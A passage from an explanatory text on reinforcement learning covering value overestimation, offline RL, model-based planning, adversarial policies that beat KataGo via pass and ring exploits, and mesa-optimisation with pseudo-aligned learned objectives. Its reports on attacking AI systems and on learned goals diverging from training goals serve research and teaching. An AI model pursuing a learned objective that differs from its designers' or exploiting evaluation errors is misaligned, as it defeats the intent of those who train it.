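target = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)).

TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors have time to shrink before the actor responds to them. It also adds a little random noise to the next action a′, so that the target reflects the value of a small neighbourhood of actions and a narrow spike in the critic's scores has less influence.

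Fujimoto and colleagues tested the parts of TD3 separately. The table gives average returns on four simulated robots after a million steps. "Retuned DDPG" is DDPG with TD3's network design and settings but none of its three changes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
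| Retuned DDPG with the two-critic minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| TD3 without the two-critic minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, taking the minimum of the two critics accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, most of it came from retuning, and taking the minimum slightly lowered the return. So overestimation was a serious obstacle on some tasks and a minor one on others. Researchers still build on this design. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses TD3 as the starting point for new methods.

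### When new data correct the critic

Ordinary training limits the damage, because the system acts on the critic's mistakes and records what happens. In the previous section's example, eight tries brought the score of the overrated action B from 10 to below 5. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimation may even help, since it can lead the actor to try unfamiliar actions and so gather data about them. Van Hasselt and colleagues are more doubtful, because maximisation bias appears only after an update and can favour actions that no longer look uncertain, whereas a deliberate exploration bonus goes to actions whose values are uncertain.

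The system corrects an error only if it tries the action, survives the result and learns from it. If the state in which B is available comes up once in 10,000 episodes, eight tries take 80,000 episodes. If B drives a robot off a ledge, the first try reveals the error but destroys the robot. A system that is no longer being trained doesn't learn from its tries. In neural networks, training on new data can also undo what the network learned earlier.

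One experiment in the 2018 paper by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup isolates the benefit to an agent of acting on its own mistakes and learning from the results. They trained two DDPG agents on Hopper at the same time and from the same replay buffer, but only one agent's actions went into the buffer, so the data showed the consequences of only that agent's choices. That agent's value estimates were stable. The other agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

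### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* (or batch) reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed set of records. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, but it means the system cannot correct its errors by trying actions and observing the results.

In the previous section's example, suppose that the records include action A, worth 5, but never action B. The critic scores B at 10 instead of 1, and no record of B is available to correct it. If an earlier state leads to this one with no immediate reward, the training target for the earlier state is 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the correct value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The critic can therefore fit every target computed from the data exactly and still be wrong about both states. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error.

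In two further tests on Hopper, DDPG learned from a million recorded steps without acting in the environment itself. One dataset came from a DDPG agent that had explored widely during training. The new agent still performed much worse than the old one, and its value estimates were unstable. The other dataset came from a fully trained agent. The new agent soon began to prefer actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Because this dataset recorded good behaviour, it contained little that would keep the value estimates of bad actions low.

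The estimates can diverge because a network's scores for different actions share parameters. In a simple example, a single state has two actions, A and B, which both give a reward of 0 and lead back to the same state, so every true value is 0. The critic has one parameter, w, and scores A as w and B as 1.2w. The dataset contains only A. If w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, because the target uses the score of the higher-scoring action, B. Fitting that target raises w to 1.08, which also raises B's score and therefore the next target. The parameter grows by 8% per round and passes 10 after 30 rounds, even though every reward is 0. If the system could act, it would take B, and training B's initial score of 1.2 towards the target of 1.08 would lower w to 0.9.

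This runaway growth requires an approximate value function, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination called the *deadly triad*. In the example, a table with separate entries for A and B would keep B's initial error but not enlarge it. Training on complete observed returns would give 0, and on-policy data would include B. *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, describes a well-known case that Leemon Baird designed in 1995. It has seven states and two actions, and the weights of a linear critic grow without bound.

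The triad makes divergence possible, but maximisation often seems to trigger it. Double DQN has all three ingredients, yet van Hasselt and colleagues found it much more stable than DQN on the games where DQN's estimates exploded. In the TD3 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics with and without slowly changing target networks. The estimates converged either way with a fixed actor, but when the actor was also learning from the critic, they diverged if the target networks changed too quickly.

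### Staying near the data

The 2018 offline paper introduced a remedy, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), which restricts the choice of actions. A generative model trained on the dataset generates actions that are likely to appear in it, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and BCQ selects the one the critic scores highest. If the data contain only A, the model should not generate B, so the critic's score of 10 for B has no effect. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a table-based version in a deterministic environment does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset.

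*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on data from a single policy. Standard off-policy algorithms did poorly, and earlier batch methods did not beat the policy that collected the data. BCQ greatly outperformed all of them.

A simpler method, TD3+BC, adds imitation to TD3. According to *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it trains the actor to mimic the recorded behaviour without building a separate model of that behaviour. In effect, the actor maximises the critic's score minus a penalty for its squared distance from the recorded action. Suppose the recorded action A is at 0, B is at 1, and the critic's score rises linearly from 5 to 10 between them. With a penalty weight of 25, the actor maximises 5 + 5a − 25a² and stops at a = 0.1. This prevents nearly all of the damage if the critic is wrong about B, but gives up nine-tenths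 of the available gain if the critic is right.

Aviral Kumar and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with CQL (conservative Q-learning), which changes the critic's scores. For each recorded state, it adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data).

The logarithm is close to the highest score in the state, so reducing the penalty lowers the highest score and raises the score of the action in the data. Suppose that the recorded rewards hold A's score at 5 and that B's score starts at 10. With a penalty weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1, B's score falls below A's after about 60 updates. Nothing in the data stops it there, so it keeps falling, more and more slowly, and drops below B's true value of 1 after roughly 640 updates.

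### What pessimism costs

TD3's minimum also replaces overestimates with underestimates in some states. With ten equally good actions and two independent critics, choosing the action with one critic and taking the lower of the two scores gives an average error of about −0.05, compared with 1.54 for a single critic. In a state with only one reasonable action, there is no selection to offset the minimum, and the average error is −0.56. Bootstrapping compounds this error too, so the bias along a path of such states settles near −5.1 at γ = 0.9. With the lowest of ten independent critics, it would settle near −13.9, as far below the true value as the earlier example was above it. Real critics share data and targets, so their errors overlap and both effects are weaker.

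Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. But the actor also collects no new data on actions it avoids. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and a new one is worth 6. Several critics' estimates for the new action average 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the algorithm subtracts one standard deviation, the new action gets 4.5 and the actor stays with the familiar one. Without data on the new action, the critics' estimates continue to differ, so the penalty remains.

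Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, objects to penalising disagreement between critics because disagreement is a sign of too little data, and a system that is still exploring should try the actions on which critics disagree. Özalp's algorithm, STAC, uses a single critic that outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each action, where σ reflects randomness in the next reward, the next state and the changing training target. The target uses μ − βσ in place of μ, and β sets the degree of pessimism. Özalp reports that STAC performs competitively with leading methods while using less computation. This pessimism makes the actor risk-averse. At β = 0.5, an action with a mean of 6 and a spread of 4 scores 4, so the actor prefers an action with a certain value of 5.

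In *CARE-VI*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) return to separating the choice of an action from its evaluation. Their method draws several candidate actions for the next state and ranks them with two critics. It keeps more candidates when their scores differ little compared with how much the critics disagree. A separately trained third critic then evaluates the selected action, and the method caps that score at the average of the other two. It gives less weight to the result when the evidence is weak. Zou and colleagues added the method to SAC, TD3 and a successor called TD7 on four simulated robot tasks, and report the highest average return in all 12 combinations of algorithm and task. They acknowledge that disagreement between critics can't reveal an error the critics share, so they add a fixed minimum level of uncertainty.

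Training several critics also takes time and memory, and Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic*, point out that penalties on unfamiliar states can make a policy too cautious. Their algorithm has no learned critic. It learns to predict the next state, simulates a few steps ahead and updates the actor using the slope of the reward along the simulated path. On tasks ranging from a pendulum to Hopper, they report faster learning and returns better than or close to those of DDPG, SAC and two offline methods. The algorithm needs to know the reward function, and its main version assumes an environment without randomness. The actor has no critic errors to exploit, but it can exploit errors in the predicted states in the same way.

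## Planning with a learned model and a learned value function

Some systems plan each action by searching for the highest estimated return. They use a learned model of the environment to predict where different actions would lead, and a critic to estimate the return from the point where the prediction stops. Evers (2026), in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, points out that because the planner maximises a learned estimate, it can exploit errors in the predicted states, the predicted rewards or the critic.

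A learned model can also be useful when the system uses it only during training. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares decision-time planning with background planning. In decision-time planning, the system searches through predicted consequences before it acts. In background planning, the model generates imaginary experience for training, which reduces the need for real data, and the trained actor acts without searching. MuZero and TD-MPC2 plan at decision time, while Dreamer plans in the background.

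### MuZero's tree search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plays board games and Atari video games without a built-in copy of their rules. MuZero uses three learned functions. A representation function turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, so it serves as both actor and critic. Training only requires the predicted rewards, values and probabilities to be accurate, so the hidden state does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

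Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps, which together make up one simulation:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the present state, follow the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), and continue until the path leaves the tree. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that action, P is the actor's probability for it, N(s,a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the total for all actions in the state. The constant c is about 1.25.
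2. *Expansion.* Use the dynamics function to predict the reward and the new hidden state, add that state to the tree, and use the prediction function to give it a value and action probabilities.
3. *Backup.* Combine the new value with the predicted rewards along the path, and update the average Q of every action on it.

Suppose the search has tried move A 12 times with an average result of 0.5, and move B 4 times with an average of 0.6. The actor gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The formula scores A at about 0.77 and B at about 0.90, so the next simulation goes through B. If that simulation ends in a state that the critic values at 0.1, B's average falls to 0.5. The scores are then about 0.78 for A and 0.76 for B, so the search returns to A.

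After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks an action according to how often the search tried each one. The search averages the values from all simulations of a move, which limits the harm from a single wrong value. If the critic's value for one position is 0.5 too high, the average for a move with 100 simulations rises by only 0.005. But the higher average leads the search to try that move more often, and the extra simulations correct the error only if the critic's values for the following positions are more accurate.

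MuZero trains its actor to reproduce the search's choices. In board games, its critic learns to predict the final result. In Atari games, the critic learns from several steps of real rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. As the actor and critic improve, they make later searches more accurate.

MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. It also beat the best previous model-free program in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as a perfect one, even in searches of 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than those used in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate there. The actor also did well in Atari without any search, so it had learned much of what planning provided.

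Inside the search tree, MuZero does not check whether a move is legal or whether the game has ended, and relies instead on what the network has learned. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training games.

### TD-MPC2's sampled plans

TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, designed for continuous actions such as motor torques, samples whole sequences of actions instead of building a tree. It has an encoder that produces a hidden state, a model that predicts the next hidden state, a reward predictor, a critic and an actor. At every time step it plans as follows:

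1. Draw a set of short action sequences, most of them from a bell curve for each step and some from the actor.
2. Run each sequence through the model and add up the predicted rewards and the critic's estimate for the end of the sequence.
3. Shift the bell curves towards the sequences with the highest scores.
4. Repeat these steps for a fixed number of rounds, then carry out only the first action of the resulting plan.

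At the next time step, TD-MPC2 observes what really happened and plans again, using the rest of the old plan as a starting point. With a horizon of three steps, the score of a sequence is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃),

where z₃ is the predicted hidden state after three steps.

Most of this score can still come from the critic. Suppose γ is 0.99 and plan A has three predicted rewards of 1 and a final value of 10. Its score is about 12.7, of which 9.7 comes from the critic. If plan B has no rewards but a final value of 15, its score is about 14.6 and the planner chooses it. If the true final value of both plans is 10, the critic's error makes the planner miss three units of reward.

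Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It outperformed SAC and DreamerV3 in all four groups of tasks. They also trained a single 317-million-parameter network to perform 80 tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, but lists reliability in real use as an open problem.

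### Dreamer's imagined practice

Dreamer trains its actor on sequences that a learned model generates. The actor proposes an action, the model predicts what follows, and the critic estimates the return beyond the end of the sequence. When Dreamer acts, its actor chooses actions directly, without search. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues tested an earlier release and found that it needed much more data than TD-MPC2 to control a simulated humanoid and was prone to numerical instability with a simulated dog.

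Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recorded data alone to collect diamonds in Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how the system first learns a world model from videos and recorded actions, then adds an actor and a reward model to the same network, and finally improves the actor by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

Dreamer's actor doesn't search, but it can still exploit errors in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a character can walk through a wall and earn high rewards, training will reinforce walking into that wall. A system that keeps collecting new data will eventually hit the wall and can then correct its model, but one that learns only from recordings can't. The same problem arises in offline reinforcement learning without a model, but here the actor can exploit the model's errors as well as the critic's.

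### How search corrects errors and also finds them

Looking ahead can reveal a critic's mistake before the system acts on it. In the earlier example, the critic scored action B at 10 when its true value was 1. If a model correctly predicts that B brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a plan starting with B scores 1, and the planner takes A. But if the outcome of B only becomes clear after ten steps, the score of a three-step plan still relies on the critic's inflated estimate, and the planner takes B.

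Search also compares many more candidates, so it is more likely to find one whose score is too high. In the previous section's example of equally good options with independent errors, the average overestimate was 1.54 for ten candidates. For a thousand candidates it would be 3.24, or less if similar plans have similar errors.

A planner can select plans that depend on errors in the model in the same way. Suppose a robot arm's training data contain no collisions, and its model predicts that the hand can pass through a table. If 5 of 1,000 sampled action sequences go through the table and those are the fastest routes to the target, the planner will choose one of them, even if the model is accurate on the other 995.

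Search can fail even when the model and critic are perfect. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. At each state, one of ten actions moves forward and the other nine lead to a permanent dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding one that stays on the chain for three steps. For ten steps, the chance is one in ten million. Taking the action with the highest value at each step would succeed every time. TD-MPC2 is less prone to this problem because its actor suggests some of the sequences, but the example helps to explain why such systems plan only a few steps ahead.

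### When the planner gathers the data

TD-MPC2's critic learns the value of the actor's behaviour, because its training target uses the action that the actor would take next. But the planner, not the actor, chooses the actions that the system carries out and records. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that this mismatch leads to severe overestimation. They compared the critic's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the actor chose the actions:

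| Task | Numbers controlling each action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

They explain the cause with a small network of states, which shows that successful planning can keep the critic from getting the data it needs. The network has two possible endings, one of which the critic overrates. From a starting point on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead finds a reward of 10 and always takes the better route. It never visits the overrated ending, so the critic's error remains. From a starting point on the right, the same error sends the planner to the worse ending. An actor that followed the critic would have visited the overrated ending at once, and the lower-than-expected reward would have corrected the estimate.

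Planning should also make the system less sensitive to the critic's errors. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a horizon of H steps, these errors affect a planner's guaranteed performance at most γᴴ⁻¹ times as much as they affect that of a policy that simply follows the critic. At γ = 0.99 and a horizon of three, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%, which is little protection against an estimate more than twenty times too high.

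Their remedy, TD-M(PC)², adds a term to the actor's training objective that rewards it for staying close to the planner's recorded actions. The critic then has to evaluate fewer actions that are missing from the data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It reduced overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks, but improved results only slightly on seven other tasks. In tests on two tasks, an actor that only imitated the planner did almost as well, which suggests that staying near the data accounts for most of the benefit.

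Chang and colleagues tested the effect of planning more directly by adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a system that learns a model only to help it represent states and actions. The planner lowered the return on 16 of 17 tasks, although MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Removing the planner from TD-MPC2 lowered the return on 12 of the same tasks and raised it on 5. The critic generally overestimated returns more where planning did harm. They measured this by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the planner obtained, so the overestimation was not limited to actions that the actor chose but the planner did not use.

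They then built MRS.Q, which combines MR.Q with planning and ten critics. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in training targets and at the end of each imagined sequence. The table gives average scores after a million steps. A score of 1 on the Gym tasks equals TD3's performance, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000.

| System | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
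|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

TD-M(PC)² again doubled TD-MPC2's score on the humanoid with hands, but it did worse on the humanoid without them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a good example for the actor to imitate. Pessimism worked better in MRS.Q, where reducing the number of critics from ten to two lowered the Gym score by 0.63. Taking the minimum of ten critics in TD-MPC2 brought smaller gains of 0.02 to 0.11. So overestimation explains much of the harm that planning did to MR.Q, but it doesn't fully explain the differences between systems.

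Another solution would be to train the critic on the planner's choices. With default settings, TD-MPC2 would then need 256 extra searches for every training update, which Chang and colleagues consider too much computation. MuZero largely avoids the mismatch because its critic learns from games played using search, and its actor learns to imitate the search.

### Go programs and trained opponents

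KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a learned actor and critic with a tree search like AlphaZero's. It has the rules of Go built in, so its search never mispredicts how a move changes the board. Any serious misjudgement must come from the learned network or the limits of the search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. Each opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an opponent that loses every game learns little.

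The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. A rule against such passes stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent against KataGo with this rule in place, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

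The opponent plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from its games and, playing online without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon lost almost every game, but after further training it again won many games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

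The table gives the attackers' win rates. The search column shows how many times the defending program's search visits positions in its tree before each move.

| Defending program | Attack | Search | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 1 million | 82% |
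| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
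| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures for one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, and the figure for 100,000 comes from 40. Still, more search clearly helped KataGo, though the attacker won most games even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware. The attack probably still worked because the search relies on the same faulty evaluations at most of the positions it reaches. The search also uses KataGo's own network to predict the opponent's moves, so it may explore little of the unusual play that makes up the attack.

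The defences increased the compute needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attacker took little compute, but a newly trained attacker always worked, at least at some search depths. They suspect that self-play contributes to the problem, since a program that only plays against itself may never have to learn how to judge these rings. The latest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions.

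### An opponent's search and the program's own

In the Go experiments, the attacker's training selected positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's search rated those positions as winning, so it chose moves that led further into them. Without this outside optimisation, KataGo might rarely have reached them. The results therefore show that a serious error can survive a very large search, but not how often a planner would find such errors by itself.

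The control experiments are better evidence on that question because the simulated robot's environment contained no adversary trying to mislead the planner. The planner exploited the critic's errors simply by choosing the highest-scoring plans. This also more closely matches a threat model from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, which concerns agents that plan using their own learned evaluations. A planner's search is a weaker test of the critic than a dedicated attacker, since it can only find errors that its candidate plans reach, but it runs at every step, even when there is no attacker.

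KataGo's weights stayed fixed during the matches, so an attacker could win the same way repeatedly. A planner that is still in training, however, can use the results to correct its critic, except for errors about states it happens to avoid, as in Lin and colleagues' small network of states.

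## When a trained actor counts as an optimiser

MuZero, TD-MPC2 and KataGo compare possible moves before acting because engineers wrote a search routine into them. A PPO actor has no such routine. Whether it is itself an optimiser, or an agent with a goal, depends partly on what those words mean. Researchers have disagreed about the word "agent" for decades. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Wooldridge and Jennings complained in 1995 that no definition was universally accepted.

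A simple example makes it easier to compare four proposed tests. A robot starts each episode in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor. A charger is at the left or right end, with equal probability, and a sensor shows which. The robot makes one move and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the charger and −1 if it doesn't. Engineers train the actor with PPO until it moves towards the charger 80% of the time, then freeze its weights.

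### Search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. For the same reason, a system's good results don't show that it is an optimiser.

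The robot's actor could be a single multiplication. If the sensor gives 1 for right and −1 for left, multiplying by 1.39 gives a preference for right over left that a softmax turns into the 80% and 20% probabilities. This policy fails the test because it never predicts where a move would lead and has no representation of reaching the charger that it could use to compare moves. A larger network could behave identically and pass, if it predicted the result of each move and favoured the one that scored better, so the robot's moves alone don't show whether its actor passes.

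The boundary is less clear for a system that uses its critic to judge candidate actions. It seems to count as an optimiser because it compares options by an explicit score, even if it looks no further than the next action. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, but they count a hard-coded tree search guided by learned networks as an optimiser.

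The training algorithm is also an optimiser by this definition, because it searches through possible network weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser* and call its criterion the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. If training produces a network that itself searches, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser. The criterion the network uses in its search is its *learned objective*. A learned optimiser is the whole network running a search algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

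Engineers choose the reward, but the learned objective comes from training, which keeps whatever objective leads to high reward in the training environment. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the learned objective match the base objective. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want.

Suppose training rewards an actor for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. An actor that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will earn the same reward. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the second actor will go efficiently to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an actor pseudo-aligned. A later section covers experiments in which agents competently pursued the wrong goal. A reflex-like actor can also go wrong in a new maze, but it has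 no learned objective in this sense, so strictly speaking it has no inner alignment problem.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training might favour search. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and training has P units of optimisation to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x units of search whenever it acts, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

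(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best amount of search is N/2, as long as N is no more than 200. Search raises the total for each kind of situation from 1,000 to only 1,002.5 when there are 10 kinds (N = 10), but from 100 to 125 when there are 100 (N = 100). Search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, because the network can work out a policy for the case in front of it.

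The robot has only two situations and needs no search. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need it either, since a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a limit on computing time would discourage learned search and that memory would make it easier. Gradient descent might also fail to find a search algorithm that helps only once most of its parts are in place.

This test examines the internal computation directly, but researchers need to understand a network's internals to apply it. The next section describes attempts to do so with an actor trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately concerned about systems that consistently push the world towards an unsafe objective, and they also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

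### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps them to predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best action for that goal but sometimes makes a mistake. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

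P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents considered, and M_device is the same average for devices.

One experiment tested whether a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons was better described as a device or an agent. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, while an agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about 4 in a billion. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was a device was about 1 in 1,000. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions rarely lead to such a hard-to-reach balloon. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device. Neither description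 fitted 100 random moves well, and the probability that the triangle was a device was 92%.

The same calculation is less decisive for the robot. Suppose an observer records ten episodes, five with the charger at each end, and the robot reaches it four times out of five at both ends. The probability of this record is 1/495 for an agent that aims for the charger with an unknown error rate, and 1/900 for a device with a separate unknown probability for each sensor reading. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore about 65%. But if the observer instead considers a device with the single rule "move the way the sensor points" and one unknown error rate, the record has a probability of 1/495 under both hypotheses, and the probability that the robot is an agent falls to 50%.

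The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how likely each one seems beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and present their definition as relative. They describe a thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, is much easier to describe by a goal, because a mechanical description would be a long list of weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words. The network plays well even without tree search, so a network like this can count as an agent on this test without containing any search.

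### Measuring how well a goal predicts actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's idea, but they measure a degree of goal-directedness. For a known utility function, which gives each outcome a number, the method works as follows:

1. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
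2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actions, using the average logarithm of the probability it gives them.
3. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

For a single decision, the policies in step 1 choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. SAC's ideal actor has the same form, with the critic's score in place of U and 1/α in place of β.

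MacDermott and colleagues work through a case just like the robot's, with a mouse and cheese. If a robot reaches its charger 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts its behaviour does the same. That policy's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing has an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the robot's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a robot that always reached the charger and 0 for one that moved at random.

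A robot that reached the charger only 20% of the time would also score 0.19, because avoiding the charger 80% of the time is as predictable as reaching it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark policies that do worse than chance. The sign matters if a critic is wrong. In the earlier example, action A was worth 5 and action B was worth 1, but the critic scored B at 10. An actor that always takes B gets the maximum of 0.69 whether the utility is the critic's score or the true value. With the sign, it gets 0.69 for the critic's score and −0.69 for the true value.

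They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a windy 4-by-10 grid where the actor must reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. As they mixed more random actions into a good policy, its goal-directedness fell towards 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to up to four and computed the best policy for each size. Goal-directedness with respect to the actual reward fell, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal.

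They also let a neural network find the utility function that best predicted the actions, and this version of the measure stayed high. The actor always went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved like an actor that valued only those squares. The goal that best predicts an actor's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the reward it was trained on, even when the actor is optimal for that reward.

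The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy is fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes is largely uninformative. If the researcher leaves out the variable that matters, the score can be far too low. The measure covers only the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical policies that differ in their first action may reach different situations and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal algorithm could avoid some of these problems, but in 2024 they considered behavioural measures more practical.

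### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the test by Orseau and colleagues could classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be the right size to block a pipe. Their reason is that the test considers only what a system actually does, and such a rock reduces the flow as well as any designed plug. They also argue that the test is unreliable when there are few possible behaviours, because each can be described briefly without mentioning a goal.

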